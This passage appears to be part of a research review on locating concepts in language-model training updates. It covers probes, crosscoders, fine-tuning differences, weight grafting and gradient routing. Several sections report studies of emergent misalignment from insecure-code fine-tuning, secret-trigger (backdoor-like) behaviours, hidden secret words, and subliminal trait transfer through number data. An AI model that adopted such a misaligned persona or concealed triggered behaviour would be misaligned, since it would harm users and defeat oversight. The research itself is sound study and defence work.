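Here n is the number of examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and both vectors are taken at the layer's input. The formula uses the activation as well as the error signal. To show that the activation matters, Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a small data set on which the exact formula and the AGOP of the outputs give different results. After training, the exact formula matched the feature matrix with a cosine of 0.994, while the AGOP had a cosine below 0.068. So in an extreme case, the directions to which a network is most sensitive can be almost unrelated to those its trained weights amplify. However, the exact formula matches the weights poorly during most of training.

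### Learned, maintained or merely used?

A high Concept Energy could mean that the model is learning the concept, that training is maintaining what the model already learned, or merely that the model's predictions depend on the concept. The score cannot distinguish these cases because squaring the error signals removes their signs.

Suppose that after "the old", the next word is a noun 60 percent of the time and an adjective 40 percent of the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an error signal of −0.5 along the noun direction when a noun comes next and +0.5 when an adjective does. The average is −0.1, so training moves the model towards nouns. Once the model has learned the correct probabilities, the two error signals are −0.4 and +0.6. They average zero, and the model has nothing left to learn about this context. But their average square has only fallen from 0.25 to 0.24.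 Because text is never fully predictable, a model can still have large error signals along a distinction it has finished learning.

Weight decay creates a similar ambiguity. If it moves a weight towards zero by 0.0001 at each step, the gradient of the loss must move the weight back by the same amount to keep it in place. Boix-Adsera and colleagues' relation describes this balance. So a concept can have a lasting gradient even when the weights that support it are not changing.

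Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated peaks may mean that a concept needs continual reinforcement, or that the model learns it at several points. The peaks could also occur because later layers start using an existing concept for a new purpose. Since the score is a share, it can rise when error signals in other directions weaken. It can also change because the new probe at each checkpoint uses different directions. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. They also note that a probe's subspace may contain properties that only correlate with the concept, that the subspace misses nonlinear structure, and that they studied only two models from one family.

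For a more direct test of learning, a researcher could average the signed outer products of activations and error signals over the batches that followed a checkpoint, then check whether the resulting weight change makes the concept easier to decode or use.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Probes require a researcher to choose the concepts in advance. A crosscoder instead finds directions without labels and matches them across checkpoints. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that processes activations from several checkpoints together. For each token, it computes one list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and uses it to reconstruct the activation at every checkpoint t:

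activation at checkpoint t ≈ D_t × f + b_t

Each feature has its own column in D_t, and this column is a vector whose length and direction can change between checkpoints. If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, training shrinks its column almost to zero, so the column's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features existed in the random initial weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and then persisted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Around the same step, most features turned to a direction nearly at right angles to their earlier one. A researcher who searched early gradients for a direction taken from the final model would therefore probably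 miss the concept. This is a good reason to train new probes at every checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues did.

More complex features tended to appear later. Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how common tokens and pairs of tokens are, which agrees with the theory that a transformer's first updates consist of such statistics. Features that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features that continue a repeated sequence or depend on wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's complexity and when it peaked was only 0.31, so timing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

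Features can also keep changing after behaviour has levelled off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided that effect by the feature's total across all three:

relative effect at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / (sum of |effects| at all checkpoints)

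A feature for the word fragment "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most at the start. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", scored 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82, although accuracy had already levelled off by 4 billion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, some features that began as specific to one language were replaced by features shared by several languages.

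These findings are evidence of increasing abstraction, but their strength depends on the labels and the choice of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that labelling features is partly subjective and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee causal effects. Ge and colleagues did remove features, and found that a few tens were enough to disrupt or restore performance on simple tasks. This shows which features a checkpoint's activations contain and which ones the model uses, but not which weight changes created them.

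An activation in a middle layer depends on all the weights below it, so a new feature could result from a change in any of those layers. A feature could even appear because unchanged weights started receiving different inputs from a lower layer. Neighbouring checkpoints may also be thousands of updates apart, and a crosscoder cannot show which of those updates, or which training texts, produced the feature. Ge and colleagues suggest adding gradient information to study what happens between checkpoints.

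He et al. came closer to observing the update by training a crosscoder on weights instead of activations. Their method follows the output matrix's vector for every token across 32 checkpoints, so a change in a feature corresponds directly to an accumulated change in that matrix. Probes trained on the token vectors showed that broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became decodable during the same early period in which the matrix reorganised. These results locate the change in one matrix and a short stretch of training, but they do not identify the individual updates responsible, and they cover only the final step from activations to words.

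Weights can also change a great deal after a concept's representation has mostly stabilized. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between token vectors in Pythia-12B with human ratings of how similar words are. The agreement between them reached roughly its final level within 10,000 steps, but the vectors continued to change rapidly. Many of the vectors that changed most in the last 85 percent of training were for rare or technical words, and they moved closer to the vectors for the same words' inflected forms. The total update over that period may therefore be large but add little to the broad similarities between words.

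## Evidence from models before and after fine-tuning

Two checkpoints from a pretraining run differ in everything the model learned between them. Fine-tuning allows a simpler comparison, because researchers choose the training data and can limit them to one subject. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the accumulated update:

accumulated update = weights after fine-tuning − weights before = sum of the updates from every step

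*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) calls this difference the "cumulative gradient". The name is accurate for plain gradient descent, but with Adam or weight decay the difference is a sum of updates rather than gradients.

### Why the total is easier to read than one step

A single update combines what the training is meant to teach with the random effects of one batch. Suppose that each step on the nut menus moves the weights by 0.05 units along a "contains nuts" direction and by 1 unit in a random direction that changes from step to step. The concept then accounts for 0.25 percent of a single update's squared length. Over n steps, the movement along the concept direction adds up to 0.05 × n, while the random movements mostly cancel and add up to only about √n. The two are equal after 400 steps, and after 10,000 steps the concept accounts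 for 96 percent of the total change's squared length.

Anything else the batches share accumulates in the same way. For example, all the menus are about food and have the same layout, and the total does not separate these properties from nuts.

The total also doesn't show when each change happened or which batch caused it. If a direction grows for half of training and shrinks for the other half, the two changes cancel, so the total could miss categories that form and later fade, like those Zhao and colleagues describe.

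Researchers can measure the total change from fine-tuning in weight space or in activation space. To get an activation difference, they run both models on the same text and subtract one model's activations at a chosen layer from the other's. The activation difference has thousands of numbers instead of the billions in the weight difference, but it does not show which weights below that layer changed.

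### Traces in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. The paper studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a game, and one to express a love of cats.

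The study ran each pair of models, one before and one after fine-tuning, on 10,000 passages of ordinary pretraining text. It recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. It then turned these averages into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the relevant tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

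In a steering test, the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model wrote about tripling the risk to increase returns. In general, the steered text closely resembled the fine-tuning data. But the models had already been fine-tuned, so the test does not show that the difference alone would produce such text in the original model.

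To avoid relying on their own interpretation, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required details, such as a particular false fact about baking. The comparison agents could question the models but did not see the differences.

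| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

In a further test on ten models with false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison started from the base model. The difference then also included all the training that had turned the base model into a chat model.

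Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example shares a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of each fine-tuned model's activation along the difference with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, as we would expect if the constant signal had been harmful there. The result for the third, Gemma3 1B, was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction disrupted the model.

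Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The ordinary text may penalise the model for representing cakes when the text is about something else, providing the kind of contrast that tools provided for animals in the earlier worked example.

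The mixing had a drawback, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, which also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models that had received broad chat training. Their success rates therefore apply to narrow fine-tuning and probably overstate how readable an ordinary accumulated update is.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Tokens and steered text still have to be interpreted. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a low-rank adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning in words. The researchers start with thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known change. They add the same adapter to every copy, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and train only the adapter until the answers are right. They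 then add the adapter to copies that weren't used to train it.

In the first test, each copy had a hidden topic. One copy talked about the NBA, the American basketball league, only if the message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 with new topics. In the second test, they fine-tuned each copy on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without containing it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. The second test is a better test of abstraction because the answer has to capture what many differently worded stories share.

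A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. The table also shows the results of using each adapter on the other kind of change.

| Adapter trained on | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

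Each adapter worked very well on its own kind of change but was almost useless on the other. The adapter for the first kind also worked on unfamiliar triggers. It had only seen triggers made of digits, but its score for Qwen3-4B was still 4.58 when the secret trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message. Adapters trained on rank-one changes also described higher-rank changes. They did well on full fine-tuning in Gemma3-4B, but less well in Qwen3-4B.

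Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. The adapters found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models tested. They suggest that a model can reveal a topic by producing a version of the hidden behaviour, but would have to run its own trigger detector in reverse to name the code. If so, the method is much better at revealing what an update makes a model do than the conditions under which the model does it.

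Under the five tests, the method provides strong evidence of readability but none about location. It is a very high-capacity probe, although evaluating it on new topics rules out simple memorisation. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the changed weights directly or to the activations they produce.

### Transplanting part of a weight change

To find which part of an accumulated update stores a new fact, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, moved parts of it into the original model. Earlier grafting methods exchanged weights once and then ran the resulting model. Nief and colleagues could exchange them separately at every token. For a component c (such as one weight matrix) and a token t, the model uses

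old weights of c, if the graft is off for c at t

new weights of c, if the graft is on for c at t

This leaves the rest of the calculation in place. Replacing an activation, by contrast, also erases whatever earlier layers had put into it.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models on roughly 10,000 examples about 1,000 invented films with real actors, then gave each model the start of a sentence like "Zendaya co-starred with". Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two positions restored almost none.

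The model can reach the answer through "enrichment", adding facts about the actor while it processes the name, or through "recall", retrieving the answer at the last token. For some models and sentences, either route alone was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT2-XL and Pythia. GPT2-XL also did far better than the other models when the new weights were used everywhere except at the last token, so it can probably extract the fact at other positions too.

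To divide the recall route further, the researchers trained two versions of each model. A "task" model learned from sentences of the same form but never saw the tested relation in the tested direction. A "relation" model saw both directions. Models trained on a relation in one direction rarely learn the reverse, so the difference between the two versions separates the tested facts from the general form of the task. In Gemma and Llama, most of the fact-specific change was in the last quarter of the layers, in the MLPs and the matrix that writes attention's results into the residual stream. The other attention weights mattered for the task in general, at the actor's name and at the last token.

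This division is more informative than one by layer. The task model's attention weights helped with pairs of actors that its training had not taught it to connect in that direction, so this part of the update must be somewhat general. The fact-specific part fits Grosse and colleagues' suggestion that models predict the next word in their upper layers. The results also differ from those of earlier experiments by Geva and colleagues, in which switching off attention did more damage than switching off MLPs. Nief and colleagues say this is because grafting replaces a calculation instead of deleting it.

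When they repeated the position test with Gemma and Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, the same two places together again restored nearly all the accuracy, but each restored less alone. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely tokens. Because they made the grafts after training, the results show only which changes the finished model uses.

### Emergent misalignment

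Emergent misalignment is the best case for an accumulated update containing an abstract concept, rather than a specific fact such as a film's cast. It is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data, and Kowal and colleagues traced it to individual examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original finding, from 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 percent on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

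The two versions had nearly the same code but differed in the apparent intent of whoever wrote it, so the code's surface form cannot explain the result. Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model infers from the bad examples what kind of speaker it is imitating, and it uses its representation of that speaker in every conversation. In the second, the weights that the narrow task needs also affect unrelated behaviour.

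Comparisons between models provide evidence for the first explanation. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice share a direction in their activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) extends the comparison to attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three versions, and the activations at those heads were partly interchangeable. However, the same heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning, so the overlap alone does not show that they are involved in misalignment.

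Nadaf looked for the shared structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B process the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore reflects how the speaker was described. He did this in four subject areas and kept four directions for each. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the sets from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. About 82 percent of the shared part lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

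Adding these directions to the activations of the original model made up to 45 percent of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. The directions are therefore enough to cause the behaviour, and fine-tuning does not have to create them. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning also prevented the misalignment. This supports the idea that a narrow update can have a broad effect by changing how strongly a model uses a concept it already has. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than the summed weight changes from separate subjects could explain, as we would expect if varied examples are better evidence about the speaker.

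Nadaf found that the directions he extracted from the updates of misaligned models had about seven times the total curvature of a random set. The concept therefore does not lie along flat directions, where the weights can move without raising the loss, even though fine-tuning shifts it easily.

### Is the concept already in the first update?

Nadaf also measured the first step of fine-tuning, which bears directly on single updates. He calculated how much Adam's first step, which moves every weight by the same amount, would change a margin M, the average log probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers, on questions unrelated to the training data:

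effect of the first step = (gradient of M) · (Adam's first step)

In 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, the step on insecure code raised the margin more than the step on the same code presented as teaching material, so the first update contains some trace of the apparent intent. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two steps shared, and other comparisons make that shared effect hard to interpret.

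| First step computed from | Cosine with the gradient of the margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

A training step on harmless chat pointed further towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. The accumulated updates of three misaligned models pointed only a fifth to a seventh as far in that direction as the first step on insecure code. Using this overlap to measure misalignment would therefore rank the cases in the wrong order. Only the comparison between two versions of the same code isolates something like intent.

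The first-step measurement predicted how much the margin changed on each group of questions over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this correlation reflects which questions are easy to shift, since the margin also rose after training on the teaching material. Judges who rated the models' free answers saw no sign of the intent effect. They rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers as misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the teaching version. Nadaf studied only one model, and larger ones may show the effect more clearly.

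### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a reader of the training data can see that the advice is bad. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data in which readers can't see it. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

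Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations by a roughly constant vector, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model reproduced the preference, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half of it. When they removed the vector from the teacher while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

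A vector for owls also affects which numbers a model predicts, because the network's weights use overlapping directions for many purposes. A student that moves towards the same vector predicts the teacher's numbers better and, as a by-product, develops a preference for owls. The owl vector has different side effects in another model. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own trait vector helped it predict numbers it had written under the same trait, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

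The explanation also predicts which traits students will acquire. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vector could change the original model's preferences. The vector had no effect for four animals, including frogs and giraffes, and no student learned to prefer them.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher's. Suppose that the teacher and the student start from the same weights and that the teacher takes one small step d towards its trait. For some unrelated input, let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about J × d. If the student takes a step of plain gradient descent to match those outputs, under squared error, then

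student's step = k × Jᵀ × (J × d)

where k is the student's learning rate and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two steps is

d · (student's step) = k × |J × d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the overlap is positive unless the teacher's step left the outputs on this input unchanged. Since d points along the negative gradient of the loss that gave the teacher its trait, the student's step also reduces that loss, even though the student never trained on it.

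For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's step is (3, 4). On the unrelated input, the model's single output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second, so the teacher's output changes by 3 − 4 = −1. To match it, the student moves in proportion to (−1, 1). Its first weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of (−1, 1) with the teacher's step is still positive, at −3 + 4 = 1. The cosine between the two steps is 0.14, so the student moves only weakly in the teacher's direction.

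If the student starts from different weights, its own table J′ replaces Jᵀ. The overlap is then no longer a square and can be positive or negative. The student's outputs also differ from the teacher's in ways unrelated to the trait.

The guarantee covers one small step. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change makes the teacher's signal clearer at first, but can reduce the share of the change that a student recovers over many steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives that the student also learns little of the trait if it sees too few outputs, or if the gradients on the unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles to those on the teacher's task. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports that, in small networks for handwritten digits, the gradient overlap stayed weakly positive throughout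 training and contributed causally to the transfer.

Whether this weak overlap had any effect in language models depended on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that the error signals on the teacher's data had a small but consistent component along the trait's vector. With plain gradient descent, the student failed to learn the vector because a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominated each step. Adam reduced the relative size of those gradients, so the small component could accumulate. The concept was present in the gradient under both optimisers but became a substantial part of the accumulated update only under Adam. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees the sign of the overlap but not its size. The students in these experiments acquired preferences only when the fine-tuning used low-rank adapters, not when it changed all the weights.

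### What the training data can reveal

Subliminal learning shows that reading the training data is not always enough to identify the concepts in an update. The numbers contain no visible reference to owls, and training another model on them may teach it nothing about owls. The concept learned depends on both the data and the starting weights. The transfer rule implies this too, because the overlaps it uses come from the network's own activations and error signals.

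The link between a concept and its trace in the data may also be arbitrary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as, in effect, a random network that turns an instruction into a pattern of numbers. On this account, instructions about tigers and lions may not produce similar patterns, even though the concepts are close. A researcher who could recognise one pattern could not expect to recognise the other.

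The accumulated update can reveal a preference that is not apparent in the training data. Minder and colleagues studied a model that had learned a preference for cats from training data made up only of numbers. The differences between its activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on ordinary web text, produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and their agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

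### Parameter decomposition as a set of units

Activation differences describe how an update changes a model's internal signals. To describe the weight changes themselves, researchers would need units smaller than a matrix and easier to interpret than a single weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the Goodfire paper mentioned earlier, proposes such units. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of outer products, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent has a "read" vector v, which determines the activations it responds to, and a "write" vector u, which it adds to the output.

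A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter for each token. Training includes a check that the model's output stays almost the same when the supposedly unimportant ones are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. An adversarial search looks for the combinations that change the output most. Without this check, a decomposition could look simple because it omitted parts the model uses.

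The method was applied to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Removing one subcomponent in the last attention layer changed the top prediction to "his". Six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could switch on others. A set that passed the adversarial training needed 150 subcomponents, so the six were not a complete account of the computation.

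For "The prince lost his crown", the corresponding subcomponents were active in both male and female contexts, which suggests that "his" is the default unless the model detects a woman. Drechsel and Herbold's contrast gradients place male and female at opposite ends of one direction. In this model, such a direction might combine two different mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using subcomponents to describe gradients, or applying the decomposition to a fine-tuning difference. The outer-product formula shows how the first would work. For one token with activation x and error signal δ, the loss rises with the strength of a subcomponent at the rate

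(x · v) × (δ · u)

A training step therefore strengthens a subcomponent that reads what is in the activation and writes against the error signal. One could then say, for example, that an update strengthens the female-pronoun subcomponent and weakens two others.

The description could be very incomplete. The 10,000 subcomponents in use span at most 10,000 directions in a space of about 28 million weights, so a random change would have less than 0.04 percent of its squared length in that span. A real update should overlap more with the span, but anything new it adds would fall outside. The decomposition is also less robust than intended, because a longer adversarial search can still drastically change the model's outputs.

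As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a description of a training step or a fine-tuning difference in these units. Bushnaq and colleagues list both as future work. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a related method, also lists comparing fine-tuned and original models as a potential application. In *SVD and VPD*, published on a personal website, bigsnarfdude describes decomposing five layers of a fine-tuned model, but the run decomposed the full weights rather than the fine-tuning difference, and it stopped at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000.

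The closest experiment restricts an update to chosen units instead of examining where an update represents a concept. Goodfire's post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* tried to destroy the 67-million-weight model's ability to predict German by training only the strength of one subcomponent, whose label mentioned German. Four tokens of German text were enough to reduce its German predictions to chance with little damage to English, while ordinary low-rank adapters needed 32. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although the training included nothing to protect them. An adapter confined to the same weight matrix damaged both, so the subcomponent, a single direction within that matrix, was a more specific location for German than the whole matrix. Training the subcomponent also damaged Italian, however, and the texts that activated it showed that it was not purely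 German.

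## Experiments that block or redirect part of the update

To test directly whether training needs one part of an update, researchers have to repeat the training with that part blocked at every step. Edits to a finished model, such as those Drechsel and Herbold made along their gender direction, can't show this because they are made after training.

In Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment, removing his directions for a reckless speaker reduced misalignment more during training than after it. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. When he trained the model normally and removed the directions only while it was answering, 64 percent of the misalignment remained. The finished model may have had other ways to express the misalignment, or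 removal after training may be a weaker operation.

### Sending updates to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network each training example can change. They do this with masks, which are numbers that multiply the error signal on its way back through the network. For a part v of the network,

error signal at v = sum over the parts u that v feeds into of (mask × error signal at u × rate at which u changes with v)

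Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 blocks the signal. The masks can differ between examples or between tokens in one text. They apply only to the backward pass, so the model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

In the simplest experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. Error signals for the digits 0 to 4 reached only the first 16 numbers, and those for 5 to 9 only the last 16. Cloud and colleagues also penalised large values, which encourages the two halves to specialise. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Such a clean split does not happen by itself, since an ordinary network trained on only one set of digits could also reconstruct the other set fairly well.

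The researchers then trained a language model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the error signal to every entry of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens whose output embeddings pointed most strongly along that entry included "California", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had blocked the signal only for "California". Adding a number to that entry made the model write about California.

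Routing also makes it possible to delete what a model has learned. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned about forests and trees, which appeared in 20 percent of the stories. They added neurons to the model, sent the updates for selected words in the forest stories to them, and deleted those neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data did.

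They explain this result by "absorption". Training on the labelled stories produces neurons that are useful for forest stories in general. These neurons also become active on unlabelled forest stories and improve predictions on them, so the error signals shrink and the other weights learn less. A comparison with a method that used separate modules for forest stories and other stories supports this explanation. Its two modules never worked on the same text, and deleting the forest module did not help unless every forest story had a label.

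A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, had mixed results. Cloud and colleagues sent the updates for 20 tokens about virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief retraining on web text, and then on two of the biology texts, reversed most of the damage, leaving the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The biology figure hardly changed when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the lasting effect extended beyond those tokens.

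The method also worked on an agent's behaviour. The researchers trained an agent to move around a small grid that contained a diamond and a ghost, and sent the updates for reaching each one to a different module. With about 5 percent of the target squares labelled, the diamond module alone performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

### What forced localisation costs

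In the experiment with children's stories, loss on the other stories rose in proportion to the amount of routed data. In a discussion of *Gradient Routing* on the forum LessWrong, the researchers agreed that the method had hurt performance a lot in that setting and said that masking the gradients of weights instead of activations worked much better.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a more basic problem with similar masks, which confined the learning of repeated texts to one group of neurons and the learning of all other texts to the rest. Even before the researchers deleted the neurons for repeated texts, the model did worse than an ordinary one. Deleting them also did more damage to its general performance as training progressed. A likely reason is that every neuron took part in every prediction, so the remaining weights adapted to the neurons marked for deletion.

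*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, selective gradient masking, that addresses both problems. The method reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge the researchers want to remove, and treats three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target knowledge | All | Reserved weights only |
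| Labelled as other knowledge | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The method in the second row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. It also masks parameter gradients directly. This is more precise than masking error signals, as the outer-product formula shows. Blocking the error signal at an MLP neuron stops the update to the pattern that activates the neuron, but not the update to the neuron's output vector, because that gradient is the neuron's activation multiplied by the error signal at the layer's output. Blocking the signal also keeps it from reaching the layers below, which changes their updates.

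In the first test, a model with 64 million weights learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 percent of what the model could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, across sizes from 8 to 64 million weights.

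Shilov and colleagues then computed gradients without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish texts produced larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, while English texts did the opposite. This is direct evidence of absorption, since no mask was forcing the Spanish updates into the reserved weights. However, in the other weights, the Spanish gradients were only slightly smaller than the English ones, even though the leakage experiment showed that these weights learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the direction of a gradient probably matters as well as its size.

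The second test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on general topics, the model's loss on biology was higher than that of a model trained without any biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Further training took 350 steps to bring the biology loss back to that of an ordinary model, the same as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It took only 50 steps when a standard method had removed the knowledge after training. Selective masking needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only the loss, so the results do not show that the method would remove a dangerous skill from a large model.

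All these methods create a location for a concept, so they do not show where ordinary training would have put it. The first entry of the residual stream had no connection with California until the masks created one, and ordinary training might have spread biology over thousands of neurons. Routing does show that updates for a concept can be confined to a small part of a network, and that related updates then tend to collect there.

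### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

To test a location that a model already uses, researchers have to find it first and then block it. Casademunt and colleagues did this in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning. They found directions for unwanted concepts in the activations and removed them at every step of fine-tuning. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, the later layers receive

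h − (h · v) × v

The loss then no longer depends on the component along v, so the error signal along v is also zero. Training cannot use or strengthen the concept at that layer. After fine-tuning, the researchers stop removing the direction and test the model.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports the main results. When Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. Nadaf points out that the directions came from comparing the original model with one that had already become misaligned, so the harmful fine-tuning had to happen once before the method could prevent it.

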